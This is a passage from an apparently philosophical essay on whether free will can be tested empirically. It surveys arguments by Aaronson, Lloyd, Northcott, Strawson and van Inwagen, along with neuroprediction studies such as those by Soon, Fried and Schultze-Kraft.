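- Someone builds a machine that forecasts people as accurately as astronomers forecast comets.
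- Every quantum state that affects decisions turns out to have a large-scale source that a predictor could have measured harmlessly. If the photons come from a laser, for instance, the predictor can examine the laser.
- Microscopic changes take far too long to affect a decision. Aaronson thinks ten seconds would be acceptable and a year would not.
- The changes leave other traces that a predictor could measure without touching the brain.
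- Physicists find a simple description of the universe's initial quantum state.

Failing to build the machine would be much weaker evidence for free will, since a better machine might succeed. Aaronson doesn't think brain-scan experiments have come close to such a machine. Years ago he wrote a simple program that guessed which of two keys a user would press next, using only the earlier presses, and it was regularly right about 70 per cent of the time.

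Aaronson remains sceptical of the freebit picture and defends it mainly as consistent and falsifiable. The picture does not answer the luck objection, because a decision that depends on a photon from the early universe is no more obviously the person's own than one that depends on a decaying atom. Aaronson can reply that he never claimed to explain what makes a choice someone's own, but then a person could pass his test and still lack the control that most philosophers mean by free will.

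### Lloyd's Turing test

Even if a machine could predict everyone, people might still be unable to predict themselves. The MIT engineer Seth Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, thinks this explains why they feel free. His test has four questions, which the person or machine answers about itself:

1. Am I a decider, meaning something that takes in information, processes it and produces a decision?
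2. Do I decide by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model and simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

Anyone who truthfully answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe they have free will. Lloyd says that anyone who answers yes to all four is lying, because such a decider cannot in general predict its decisions faster than it can make them.

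His proof uses a standard technique from computer science. Suppose all deciders must answer yes-or-no questions within a fixed time limit, and some general method can work out any decider's answer to any question within the same limit. If we number the deciders and the questions, we can build a new decider that takes a question, say number 12, uses the method to find out how decider 12 would answer it, and gives the opposite answer. The new decider works within the time limit, so it must also be on the list, say as number 57. When it receives question 57, it has to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. The general method therefore cannot exist, and any method that works for all deciders must sometimes take longer than the deciders themselves.

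The proof does not show that any particular human decision is hard to predict. Lloyd recalls that he used to study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, while his wife knew exactly what he would order. Aaronson points out that the proof doesn't rule out prediction by an outsider with slightly more computing power than the decider. Such a predictor could write down Bob's choice, seal it in an envelope and let him open it after he chooses. Lloyd accepts that a neuroscientist might predict a decision before the decider knows what it will be.

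Lloyd's test assesses whether a decider is likely to believe that it is free. Despite its name, the test cannot show whether the decider has free will, and a fully determined decider could pass. A thermostat fails because it is too simple to model itself, but Lloyd thinks a computer's operating system could pass. He leaves the philosophical question open, since compatibilists can say his results justify a central feature of free will and incompatibilists can say they explain the illusion of it.

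### Tests from integrated information theory

In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) argue that a free choice can be completely predictable. Someone with strong reasons for a choice should make it again whenever the circumstances are the same. In their view, whether the choice is free depends on whether the person is conscious of alternatives and reasons, and whether these cause the decision and the action. They call this "a fork in the mind", as opposed to a fork in the road ahead.

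Their account depends on integrated information theory, which explains consciousness by the power of a system to affect itself as a whole, beyond what its separate parts can do. The theory identifies a person's consciousness with the structure of causes and effects in the part of the brain where this power is greatest, the "main complex". Tononi and colleagues propose to compare four hand movements that look the same from outside:

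| What triggers the movement | Where the theory predicts the cause will be |
|---|---|
| A tap on a tendon, producing a reflex | Outside the main complex |
| Magnetic stimulation of the motor cortex | Outside the main complex |
| An urge to move, as in Libet's task | A small part of the structure within the main complex |
| Deliberation about which charity should receive a donation | A large part of the structure within the main complex |

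If researchers traced deliberate choices to causes outside the main complex, these predictions would fail. But that would count against free will only if the theory of consciousness were right, and Tononi and colleagues agree that the theory has to pass its own tests first. They also hold that today's digital computers cannot genuinely cause anything, however intelligently they behave. On their account, an operating system that passed Lloyd's test would therefore have no free will, even if it believed it did.

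## The argument that free will stays untestable even when defined

Balaguer and Aaronson each described discoveries that would count against free will as they define it. In *Free Will is Not a Testable Hypothesis* (2018), the philosopher Robert Northcott doubts that researchers can make such discoveries, even when a clear definition shows them what evidence they need.

Northcott begins with an incompatibilist definition. Free people can influence the world independently of earlier physical causes, and they control what they do, which distinguishes free behaviour from random behaviour. By a test he means an investigation that other people can carry out, such as a brain scan, so Ruth's own feeling that she chose freely doesn't count. His argument goes like this:

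1. To verify free will, researchers would have to show that no earlier physical causes fully fixed a decision.
2. They cannot show this in a living brain.
3. To falsify free will, they would have to predict decisions perfectly from brain activity, before people consciously make them.
4. They are unlikely ever to predict decisions that well.
5. So they can neither verify nor falsify free will, at least in the near future.

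Northcott does not claim that this kind of free will is unintelligible or that science has to reject it. Premises 2 and 4 concern what researchers can do in practice, and new methods could prove them wrong. He leaves open whether this kind of free will could be tested in the distant future, though he sees no particular reason for optimism.

### Showing that a cause is absent

Northcott accepts that when Ruth holds out the wallet, her brain activity sends the nerve impulses that move her arm. Some of that activity corresponds to her conscious decision, and he asks whether anything earlier fully determined that decision. Free will allows earlier causes, such as a habit of honesty, to make the decision more likely, provided they leave some room for her to decide otherwise.

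Neuroscientists cannot fully explain most decisions, but that is not evidence that the decisions are free, because they may have causes that nobody has found yet. To show that a decision is free, researchers would have to show that it has no such cause.

Scientists can sometimes prove that a cause is absent. They can seal a radioactive atom in a box and show that nothing outside makes it decay. To find out whether a vaccine causes a disease, they can compare people who had it with people who did not. Neither method works for decisions, because nobody can cut a working brain off from everything that might influence it, and there is no control group of people who make decisions without brain activity. Northcott concludes that only a complete causal account of the brain would be enough to show that a cause is absent.

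He may be asking for too much here. If a decision depended on one event that physicists had good reason to think undetermined, such as the arrival of a single photon, the decision would be undetermined too, and researchers could know this without mapping the rest of the brain. Finding such an event would be extremely hard, but easier than explaining everything. It would verify only half of Northcott's definition, because researchers would still have to show that Ruth controlled the outcome.

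### Why prediction would have to be perfect

Northcott argues that perfect neuroprediction would be the best evidence that earlier physical causes fully determine people's decisions. Researchers would have to predict every choice correctly from brain activity, before the person reported having decided. Suppose a predictor is right 95 times in 100. The five misses might be due to free will, chance events in the brain or a badly placed electrode, and the success rate doesn't show which.

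Even perfect neuroprediction might not refute free will. Northcott imagines a society in which everyone always does their duty for the right reasons. Anyone who knew what duty required could predict what these people would do, yet they might be acting freely. He also mentions Mele's suggestion that people might freely make a decision and become aware of it only partway through, in which case a prediction a fraction of a second ahead would prove little. Northcott sets these objections aside because he wants to show that free will is untestable even if perfect neuroprediction would refute it.

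But he needs perfect predictions only because he defines free will as *some* capacity to act independently of earlier causes, so any gap in the predictions leaves room for it. Under Balaguer's stricter definition, predictions far short of perfect could refute free will by showing that something unconscious shifts the odds in every torn decision. So whether free will stays untestable once defined depends on which incompatibilist definition one uses.

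### What researchers have predicted so far

Libet recorded only trials that ended in a movement, so he could not say how often a readiness potential appears without a movement. Later researchers tried to predict what people would do.

*The Unconscious Formation of Motor and Abstract Intentions* (Soon, 2017) describes the best-known attempt, an experiment by Haynes and his colleagues in Leipzig. The researchers first tested 36 people to find some who pressed a left and a right button about equally often without being told to. They scanned 14 of them and analysed data from 12. In the scanner, participants watched letters that changed every half second, pressed either button when they felt the urge, and then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. They waited about 22 seconds on average before pressing, and in nearly nine trials out of ten they reported deciding within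 the second before they pressed.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes a few seconds after brain cells become active. Overall activity in the predictive regions was the same before left and right presses, so the researchers trained a program to find differences in the fine pattern of activity. It found them in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, and in a region of the parietal cortex around the precuneus. The differences appeared seven seconds before participants reported deciding, or up to ten seconds after allowing for the delay in blood flow. The program predicted left or right with about 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

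For each five-minute run, the researchers estimated one typical pattern for the left presses and one for the right presses. The program learned from nine runs and then labelled the two patterns from the tenth. Northcott describes the predictions as correct roughly 60 per cent of the time, which wrongly suggests that the program forecast each press separately. Combining several presses reduces noise, so the accuracy for a single press would probably have been lower. Aaronson's simple program, which used only a person's earlier key presses, was more accurate than the one that used the scanner.

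In *Predicting free choices for abstract intentions* (2013), Soon, He and colleagues asked people to decide freely whether to add or subtract numbers. The researchers could decode the choice from activity in the medial prefrontal and parietal cortex four seconds before people were aware of making it, again with about 60 per cent accuracy. Because the choice was not tied to either hand, the early activity could not simply have been preparation to move a hand.

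Itzhak Fried and colleagues recorded brain activity more directly, through electrodes that surgeons had placed in patients' brains. Lavazza reports that they recorded 1,019 neurons in 12 people who moved a finger whenever they liked. More and more neurons changed their activity over the second and a half before people reported deciding to move. Using 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area, a region involved in preparing movements, the researchers could predict the decision on single trials with more than 80 per cent accuracy, 700 milliseconds before its reported time. They predicted that a decision to move was coming, whereas Soon and colleagues predicted which option people would choose.

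Percentages make weak predictions look stronger than they are. Learning which of two equally likely options someone took gives one bit of information. If a predictor has accuracy *a* and errs equally often in both directions, the prediction supplies this much of that bit in advance:

I = 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a)

For 60 per cent accuracy, the formula gives 1 + 0.6 × (−0.74) + 0.4 × (−1.32), or about 0.03. The table shows the result for each study, assuming its two outcomes were equally likely, and includes a hypothetical predictor for comparison.

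| Predictor | What it predicts | Time before reported decision | Accuracy | Information, out of 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon and colleagues, 2008 | Left or right button | 7 to 10 seconds | About 60% | 0.03 |
| Soon and colleagues, 2013 | Adding or subtracting | 4 seconds | About 60% | 0.03 |
| Fried and colleagues, 2011 | Whether a decision to move is coming | 0.7 seconds | Over 80% | 0.28 |
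| Hypothetical | Either of two options | Any | 99% | 0.92 |

A predictor with 60 per cent accuracy is a fifth of the way from guessing to certainty, but it supplies only 3 per cent of the information needed to know the choice. The other 97 per cent does not measure anyone's freedom, because the scanner in the 2008 study could have missed much of what determined the choice. It took one picture every two seconds and could not distinguish anything smaller than a cube three millimetres wide, which holds hundreds of thousands of brain cells.

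The formula also assumes that every prediction is equally uncertain. Balaguer suggested that some participants had unconsciously formed plans. If a fifth of the choices followed plans and a better scanner could pick those out, its predictions would be certain for those choices and no better than chance for the rest. Its overall accuracy would still be 60 per cent, but it would supply 0.2 bits per choice on average. Researchers could therefore test Balaguer's explanation by checking whether their predictions are much more reliable on some trials than on others.

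### The point of no return

In 2016, Schultze-Kraft and colleagues used a game to test whether people can still stop after a computer detects that they are preparing to move. Participants tried to press a button while a light was green. A computer analysed their EEG and turned the light red when it detected a readiness potential, and participants then had to try not to press.

Participants could often cancel the movement even after the readiness potential had begun. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, which summarises the results, puts the point of no return at about 200 milliseconds before the movement. If the signal came later, participants could not avoid moving. Matsuhashi and Hallett had earlier put this point at about 130 milliseconds, according to *Probing for Intentions*. The point probably also varies from one movement to the next.

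On average, a movement becomes unstoppable at about the time Libet's students said they first became aware of wanting to make it. This makes it harder to argue that the readiness potential determines the movement before the person is aware of wanting to make it. A prediction based on the start of the potential would have been wrong whenever the red light came early enough for the person to stop.

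The game does not show that participants were free in Northcott's sense. A red light is a new cause, and without it the earlier brain activity might have led to a press every time. Changing the light therefore cannot show whether someone could have held back with nothing changed, which is what an incompatibilist wants to know.

### Bombs and rubies

In September 2026, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and the University of California, Berkeley published a study of choices that people make for reasons. Nautilus' *How Your Brain See-Saws between Risk and Reward* (2026) describes a video game in which players walk through a dungeon and decide whether to enter each hallway, where they can see the number of treasure chests and lit bombs. Rubies from the chests add to their score and explosions reduce it, but the bombs do not always go off. The six players were patients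 with epilepsy or psychiatric conditions who already had electrodes in the orbitofrontal cortex.

Two patches of this region produced opposing signals, one for entering a hallway and the other for staying out. When a hallway held only treasure, the "go" signal quickly became dominant. When treasure and bombs were evenly matched, dominance switched back and forth between the two signals before settling on one. The researchers could predict a player's choice half a second ahead, with an accuracy that Nautilus reports only as "better than chance".

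UCSF's *Brain Activity Can Predict a Risky Decision Before It's Made* (2026) involves a choice closer to the decisions people care about than pressing one of two buttons for no reason, but it is weaker evidence on whether decisions begin unconsciously. Its headline could mean before players decided or before they acted. The half second is the time before they acted, and by then they may already have known what they were going to do. Also, anyone who could see a hallway full of treasure and no bombs could predict that the player would go in. When brain activity predicts a choice because it reflects the player's reasons, the prediction resembles those in Northcott's dutiful society and need not count against freedom.

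### Noise and chaos

Northcott has two reasons for thinking that neuroprediction will never be nearly perfect. One is that successful models of complex systems, including models of the brain, are usually probabilistic. Neuroscientists cannot say exactly when a cell in the cortex will fire, so they work with its average rate. Models of monkeys' decisions are in some ways better than models of people's, because researchers can put more instruments into a monkey's brain, but these models are probabilistic too. Northcott sees no trend towards deterministic models.

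Some of the randomness may be useful. Northcott quotes the neuroscientist William Newsome, who compares occasional random choices to mutations, because both allow a wider search than a fixed procedure would. An animal that always fed at the best place it knew would never find a better one. If brains have evolved to behave unpredictably, better instruments will not remove the unpredictability.

The other reason is chaos, in which small errors grow rapidly. Suppose an error in measuring someone's brain doubled every tenth of a second (an invented rate). After two seconds it would be about a million times larger, so researchers would need measurements about a million times more precise to forecast a decision two seconds away as well as one about to happen. Nobody knows whether the brain systems behind decisions are chaotic, but Northcott argues that assuming they are not would be an act of faith.

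Northcott explains why these obstacles do not prove that free will exists. A decision that nobody can predict may still be determined, because the researchers' model may have left something out. Perfect predictions, by contrast, would show that the causes researchers had measured were enough to determine the decision.

His argument is strongest as a case that prediction can't be perfect. It is less clear why accuracy must stay near today's levels, because random firing in single cells can average out over thousands of them, just as a casino can predict its yearly takings quite well without being able to predict a single spin of the roulette wheel. Neuroscientists could investigate whether decisions are more like the single spin or the yearly takings, and the answer may differ between a torn decision and an easy one.

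### Duhem, Quine and the burden of proof

The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that nobody can test a hypothesis on its own. A test also relies on auxiliary assumptions, and when a prediction fails, one of those may be at fault. Nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory and gave up the assumption that they knew of every planet, which led them to Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, some looked for another planet, but there was none. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's later explained the orbit.

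On this view, everything is testable to some degree, because people can revise any belief if they are willing to revise enough others. Northcott therefore asks more narrowly whether a test can settle a dispute between people who hold particular beliefs. It can if both sides share the relevant auxiliary assumptions or can test those assumptions separately. For example, astronomers who disagreed about Uranus could point a telescope at where the new planet was supposed to be.

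Believers and sceptics about free will have no such telescope. Northcott thinks they could agree about what would verify or falsify free will and still disagree about what to believe in the meantime, because each side thinks it can keep its view until someone disproves it. Their disagreement rests on deeper questions that more brain recordings will not settle, such as whether everything real has a physical explanation, or whether a brain recording should outweigh a person's own experience of choosing.

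Northcott considers the reply that researchers don't need 100 per cent, because a figure like 99 would shake most people's belief in free will. He agrees that something close to 99 might, but he doubts that researchers will ever reach it, and he thinks 80 or 90 per cent would change few minds. In his view, researchers can't get evidence strong enough to change anyone's core beliefs.

### Compatibilist free will

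Northcott accepts that researchers can often test for free will as compatibilists define it. It may be easy to see, for instance, whether someone signed a contract with a gun to their head. But he divides the question into two steps, the first of which is to find out whether compatibilism is true. Free will is testable if compatibilism is true and untestable if incompatibilism is true. No experiment can settle this first step, because what any finding implies depends on people's philosophical commitments. He concludes that the existence of free will is untestable overall.

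Medicine has a similar problem with death. Some people think a patient dies when the brain permanently stops working, and others think a patient whose heart is still beating on a ventilator is alive. No test can show which definition is right, but doctors can test for brain function and for a heartbeat. It would be misleading to call death untestable when each definition has a good test.

If compatibilist free will is as testable as Northcott allows, his conclusion about it is much the same as the argument that no experiment can settle the question of free will without a definition. Only the incompatibilist part of his paper shows that a definition might not help, because the evidence is so hard to get.

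### Does a test have to be decisive?

Northcott counts free will as untestable because no available evidence would make either side give up its view. By that standard, whether a claim is testable depends on people's willingness to change their minds as well as on the evidence. Someone could make the shape of the earth untestable by refusing to trust any photograph. Northcott would answer that all claims about testability depend on what people already believe, and that believers and sceptics about free will are not being unreasonable. But evidence can also change how confident people are without settling the question, and Bayes' theorem gives the size of that change.

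Suppose neuroscientists predict important decisions with 90 per cent accuracy, several seconds before people report having made them. No one has done this. Amina and Tom both start out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that people have free will, but they hold different bridge premises. Amina thinks a free decision must begin consciously, while Tom thinks it only has to respond to reasons.

Amina would be surprised by the result if people had free will, so she gives it a probability of 0.1 in that case and 0.6 if they do not. Tom sees less conflict. He gives it 0.5 if people have free will, and 0.6 if they do not, because decisions that are settled early might ignore reasons that turn up late. The probability each should now give to free will is:

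P(free will, given the result) = 0.5 × p / (0.5 × p + 0.5 × q)

Here p is the probability of the result if people have free will, and q is its probability if they do not.

| | p | q | Belief in free will before | After one result | After two results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 0.1 | 0.6 | 50% | 14% | 3% |
| Tom | 0.5 | 0.6 | 50% | 45% | 41% |

Amina and Tom agree about the experiment, the statistics and how to reason, but after one result they are 31 percentage points apart. After a second, independent result of the same strength, the gap is 38 points. So reasonable people with different bridge premises can disagree more after seeing new evidence, much as Northcott would expect.

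The example is also less favourable to him because Tom's estimate changes too. After ten such results it would reach 14 per cent, the same figure Amina reached after one. Ten real studies would count for less than ten independent results, since they would share many of their methods and flaws. But only someone who thought the result exactly as likely with free will as without it could ignore such results however many there were. For everyone else, free will is testable to a degree, even if no single experiment settles it.

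People can also be unsure which bridge premise is right. Suppose Leila gives Amina's and Tom's premises even odds, and doesn't treat the result as evidence for either. After one result, her belief in free will would be halfway between theirs, at about 30 per cent. The experiment has given her a good reason to change her mind, even though she hasn't settled the philosophical question. Northcott describes two entrenched sides and leaves out people like her.

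Real results have been much weaker than this imaginary one. Predicting left and right button presses with 60 per cent accuracy should hardly change Tom's view, and it should change Amina's only to the extent that she thinks those presses resemble decisions that matter.

### Agent causation and the laws of physics

Derk Pereboom thinks the evidence already counts against agent-causal libertarianism. In theories of this kind, such as Chisholm's, a free decision is caused by the person rather than by any event inside the person, like a wish or a burst of brain activity.

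Suppose the laws of physics are probabilistic and give Ruth's brain a 70 per cent chance of producing the decision to hand in a wallet. If the decision is up to her as an agent, it is hard to see why, over many such occasions, she should hand in the wallet 70 per cent of the time. Northcott reports Pereboom's argument that such a match would be a statistically implausible coincidence. If people could make decisions in this way, we should expect their behaviour to depart from the physical probabilities, and nobody has observed any departures.

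How unlikely the coincidence is depends on what one expects free agents to do. Suppose an agent makes ten kinds of decision, and its own rate for each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. If none of the physical odds are close to 0 or 100 per cent, the chance that one rate falls within three percentage points of the physical odds is about 6 per cent. The chance that all ten do is 0.06¹⁰, which is less than one in a trillion.

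Two defenders of agent causation, Timothy O'Connor and Randolph Clarke, had already argued in the 1990s that observation could not settle whether it exists. O'Connor wrote that an event caused by an agent would be "indistinguishable from one which was essentially random". Clarke held that we could not tell by observation whether an indeterministic world contains agent causation. If they are right, choices that match the physical odds are no evidence against free agents, because an agent's power might work within those odds. Ruth's honesty could help make the chance 70 per cent, while she settles what happens on each occasion.

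That answer protects the theory, but if a world with agent causes looks exactly like a world without them, no experiment could support the theory either. Its defenders then have to rely on philosophical arguments or on the experience of choosing. Northcott takes no side in the dispute, which he says depends on whether we have good grounds for expecting free choices to follow any particular pattern. He thinks agent-causalists are not clearly irrational to reject Pereboom's conclusion, and by his standard that makes their theory untestable.

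Pereboom's argument also has a gap that better science could fill. Physicists have found no departures from their laws where they have looked, but nobody has calculated the physical odds of a human decision and compared them with what people do. Suppose someone thinks agent causation has a 50 per cent chance of being true. They think that, if true, it would have a 90 per cent chance of producing departures, but that there was only a 10 per cent chance of anyone having noticed such departures by now. The absence of reports should lower their belief only to about 48 per cent. If physicists could calculate the odds and were sure to notice any departure, finding none should lower it to 9 per cent.

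## The argument that the concept is incoherent, or is several concepts

Better physics would help only if "free will" names something that a person could have or lack. Some philosophers deny that it does, for three reasons that people often confuse. Free will might be impossible by definition, like a largest prime number. The phrase might have no single consistent meaning. Or neuroscientists who say that a brain decides might be misapplying a word that ordinarily describes people, not their organs.

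These claims don't support one another. Mathematicians can prove that there is no largest prime because "largest prime" has a clear meaning. Likewise, anyone who proves that free will is impossible must have given "free will" a clear meaning. The complaint that neuroscientists misuse ordinary words makes sense only if those words have a correct use.

### Strawson's Basic Argument

Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that nobody can be truly responsible for anything they do. By "truly responsible" he means responsible in such a way that it at least makes sense to suppose that eternal torment in hell could be a just punishment for some people and eternal bliss in heaven a just reward for others. A reader can understand this idea without believing in heaven or hell.

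What he calls the Basic Argument sets out in full the regress that rules out ultimate self-creation. Applied to Ruth, it runs as follows:

1. When Ruth acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is mentally, including her preferences and values.
2. So to be truly responsible for what she does, she must be truly responsible for how she is, at least in some mental respects.
3. To be truly responsible for that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in making herself so.
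4. She could choose how to be only by using preferences and values that she already had.
5. To be truly responsible for the result, she must also have chosen those earlier preferences and values.
6. But she could choose those only by using still earlier ones, and so on without end.
7. Nobody can complete an endless series of choices, so Ruth cannot be truly responsible for how she is or for what she does.

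None of these steps requires determinism. Chance may have helped form Ruth's character, but she is no more responsible for chance events than for her genes. Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, but he thinks that how they try to change, and how well they succeed, depend on what they were already like.

If the argument is sound, Libet's experiment was not needed to decide whether his students had free will. Even if the conscious wish had come first every time, they would still have acted from characters they did not create. Strawson also thinks that determinism is unfalsifiable, and that libertarians who make responsibility depend on indeterminism therefore cannot hope to know whether anyone is responsible.

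Most critics reject step 2. Compatibilists say that Ruth is responsible if she acts without compulsion, threats or similar pressures, however she came to be honest. Strawson agrees that people can be responsible in that sense, but he denies that this kind of responsibility would make punishment ultimately just. Robert Kane answers that people partly make themselves through undetermined efforts of will, and Strawson replies with a version of the luck objection. Others picture a self that stands apart from Ruth's character, considers what her character inclines her to do, and then decides. But this self's decisions also depend on how it is, so the regress starts again.

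Strawson reports that the argument convinced almost all his students over fifteen years. The only two who rejected it were religious and thought we know too little to rule such responsibility out. Ordinary opinion may be less settled than this suggests. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that common sense partly supports the demand for self-creation and partly contradicts it. For example, we may excuse a cruel man a little when we learn about his childhood but still blame him for what he did.

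The regress is hard to fault, so the argument is strong against anyone who accepts step 2. Strawson concedes that people can define "truly responsible" in other ways. He thinks his definition matters because it captures what most people mean by moral responsibility, but the Basic Argument does not prove that most people mean this.

### Conditions that conflict

In *The Non-Reality of Free Will*, the philosopher Richard Double also concludes that nothing could satisfy the concept, whatever reality is like. Strawson argues that nobody could meet one particular condition, while Double thinks that our ideas about responsibility and free choice conflict with each other.

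The concept of free will could be incoherent if people expect a free choice to follow from the person's reasons, but also expect that it could have gone the other way with those reasons unchanged. The more completely a choice follows from the reasons, the less it could have gone the other way. No choice could fully meet both expectations, so a brain scan could only show which one a choice met.

Double also argues that people who call an act free, or blame someone for it, are expressing an attitude and not stating anything true or false. Saying that Ruth acted freely would then be rather like applauding her. Experiments could still affect whether we applaud. If a neurologist found that a seizure had moved Ruth's arm, we would stop applauding, but the finding would not have shown that the applause was false. Francén and Stråge (2025) return to Double's work to ask whether views about the nature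 of morality limit which theories of free will are plausible.

Some evidence suggests that individual people have conflicting intuitions about free will. Knobe (2026), in *Conflicting Intuitions*, discusses a study that described a deterministic universe to 5,268 people. About half said that a person in that universe has free will, and half said the opposite. Knobe argues that most individuals are drawn to both answers and have to pick one, though the two halves might instead have different concepts. His most direct evidence concerns legal rules, such as a ban on dogs in a restaurant. Across several cases, most participants sometimes followed the wording of a rule and sometimes its purpose.

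Knobe calls the existing evidence indirect and inconclusive. Even if people's intuitions do conflict, that doesn't prove the concept is incoherent, because one of the intuitions may be mistaken. Similarly, a straight stick looks bent in water, but that doesn't show that the concept of straightness is incoherent.

### Van Inwagen's advice

In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, van Inwagen (2025) gives this advice about the phrase "free will": "don't use it". He had already censored the phrase in the title of a 2017 paper, "The Problem of Fr** W*ll" (listed in *Papers by Peter van Inwagen*).

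Van Inwagen finds one clear ordinary use of "free will". Saying that Sally signed a contract of her own free will means that nobody forced her to. But when Sally reads in the newspaper that psychologists have shown free will to be an illusion, she doesn't take them to mean that everyone always acts under threat. She thinks she understands the headline, but according to van Inwagen "free will" means almost nothing to her there, like "energy" in a leaflet about acupuncture.

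Libet's work is the reason for the "almost". Van Inwagen admits that ordinary people would deny free will to anyone whose conscious volitions had no effect on what they did. He thinks this is a small concession, because one necessary condition does not give the term a meaning. But a sceptic needs only one necessary condition that people fail to meet. If experiments showed that conscious volitions never contribute to action, then by van Inwagen's own account people would lack free will in the everyday sense. Libet's timings fall far short of showing that.

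Van Inwagen recalls that philosophers in the 1960s used "free will" as an abbreviation. Doing something freely meant doing it when one could have done otherwise. Later philosophers treated this as a theory of what free will is and tried to improve it, some by adding ultimate responsibility and others a special kind of causation. He thinks they were correcting an abbreviation, and that nobody can be wrong about what free will is because the phrase doesn't express a concept.

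He restates the old problem as two questions:

1. Someone is deciding between two courses of action. If determinism is true, can she be able to take either one?
2. If nobody in her position is ever able to take either one, is anything ever anyone's fault?

His answer to the second question uses the example of Henry, who promises to feed van Inwagen's cat but accepts an invitation to Camp David instead, and the cat starves. If the death is Henry's fault, there is something he should have done. But if he had asked a friend for advice, "You should feed the cat" would have been the right answer only if he was able to feed it. So if people are never able to act differently than they do, nothing is anyone's fault.

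Van Inwagen then adds a neurosurgeon who would have changed Henry's mind if he had decided to stay, though she never needs to act. Van Inwagen thinks advising Henry to stay would now be wrong, because Henry can't stay. Anyone who judged that Donald voted freely despite Ms White will probably say the cat's death is still Henry's fault, and will reject the principle about advice.

Dropping the phrase makes the problem clearer but not empirical. Both questions are about what would follow if determinism, or its supposed consequences, were true. Experiments could help to show whether people's choices are determined, but van Inwagen's point about the words "could have" applies here too. "You could have ended my career" can mean that a careless remark nearly did so, or that you had the power to do it. Physical evidence that a choice might have gone differently would not by itself show that the person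 was able to make it go differently.

### Do brains decide?

In their 2003 book, *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argue that brain researchers misuse words such as "decide", "believe" and "want", which they say apply only to whole human beings and to creatures that behave like them. Applying these words to a brain is an example of what they call the mereological fallacy, which means giving a part a property that only the whole can have. On their view, Ruth's brain makes it possible for her to decide to hand in the wallet, but it doesn't decide, just as an engine makes it possible for an aeroplane to fly but doesn't fly by itself.

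They also object to Libet's idea of a voluntary movement. An urge to sneeze does not make the sneeze voluntary, and people sign their names voluntarily without feeling any urge to. In a 2014 paper, Hacker and the neurologist Parashkev Nachev argued that to act voluntarily is to exercise a two-way power, the power to do something or refrain from it. On that view, no inner event makes a movement voluntary, so researchers who look for one will not find it.

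De Caro (2013), in *In the Offing?*, finds a smaller sign of the same carelessness in the abstract of the 2008 study by Soon and colleagues, which puts the word "free" in scare quotes. De Caro takes this to show that the researchers assumed, without argument, that a decision with causes in the brain can't be free.

Daniel Dennett replied to Bennett and Hacker that scientists can usefully apply such words to parts of a person in a weakened sense. People say that a computer remembers a password without supposing that it remembers as a person does. A sceptic can also make the challenge without saying that a brain decided anything, by claiming that unconscious activity caused the student's wrist to move before she was aware of wanting to move it. Hacker's criticism therefore counts against many headlines, but not against every argument from Libet's experiment. It is strongest against sceptics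 who treat the urge that the students reported as if it were the decision itself.

The neuroscientist Tom James makes a more radical argument in *Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions*, published in the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* in 2026. He rejects the "sense-think-act" model, in which the brain takes in information, decides, and then moves the body. He argues that there is no separate deciding stage between sensing and acting. He limits the argument to fairly simple choices, excluding long reasoning and problem-solving. He discusses volition but not whether people have free will.

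James compares a decision to an object's centre of gravity. Moving part of the object moves its centre of gravity, but nobody can move the object by first moving its centre of gravity, which only describes how its weight is distributed. He thinks a decision similarly describes what the nervous system is doing. Neural activity produces both the action and the experience of deciding, so the two go together without one causing the other. On this view, calling the decision a cause is what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle named a category mistake, like saying that a university called the police when its president did.

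James's other example is a robot that turns towards targets and backs away from collisions. If the targets are in alcoves along the walls, the robot starts to follow the walls, as if it had worked out a strategy. Its designers gave it no rule for following walls and no part that makes decisions. On whether decisions exist, James says "Of course they do" in Indiana University's *We do not have a decider in our brain*. He denies only that the brain needs a decision process to produce behaviour that we describe as making decisions.

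The argument combines an empirical claim with a philosophical one. Whether the brain has a separate deciding stage is an empirical question, but James did no experiments or brain scans, as Nield (2026) points out in *A Neuroscientist Says Your Brain May Not Actually Make Decisions*. Other researchers have moved away from a strict sequence of stages while still treating decisions as brain processes. Chandrasekaran, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *No Central Executive?*, review evidence that decisions form across many areas at once. A process spread across the brain in this way can still be a process of deciding. Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, recorded brain activity from 49 adults to test whether signals found when people judge what they see also appear when they choose freely.

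The weaker of the two claims, that decisions can't cause actions, is philosophical. James counts decisions as non-physical, but many physicalists think that a decision is a pattern of brain activity, in which case it can move an arm. Similarly, temperature describes the average motion of molecules, and a stove's high temperature can burn someone. James also calls a decision both a description of neural activity and an effect of it. An object's centre of gravity isn't something extra that the object produces, so if decisions are like centres of gravity, it's misleading to treat a decision as a second effect alongside the action.

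If James were right about causation, no act would meet the requirement that a conscious decision help to cause it, and researchers would not need timing experiments to show this. If he is right only about the missing stage, researchers should be more careful about saying that a signal came "before the decision", since a decision may not happen at a single moment.

### Banning the words

Two people have a verbal dispute when they seem to disagree about the world only because they disagree about what a word means. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel. He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but he is never behind it. The disagreement ends once people see that "go round" could mean either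 thing.

Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and see whether the two sides can still find part of the original dispute to disagree about. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal, unless the word is so basic that the language has no other words for stating the disagreement.

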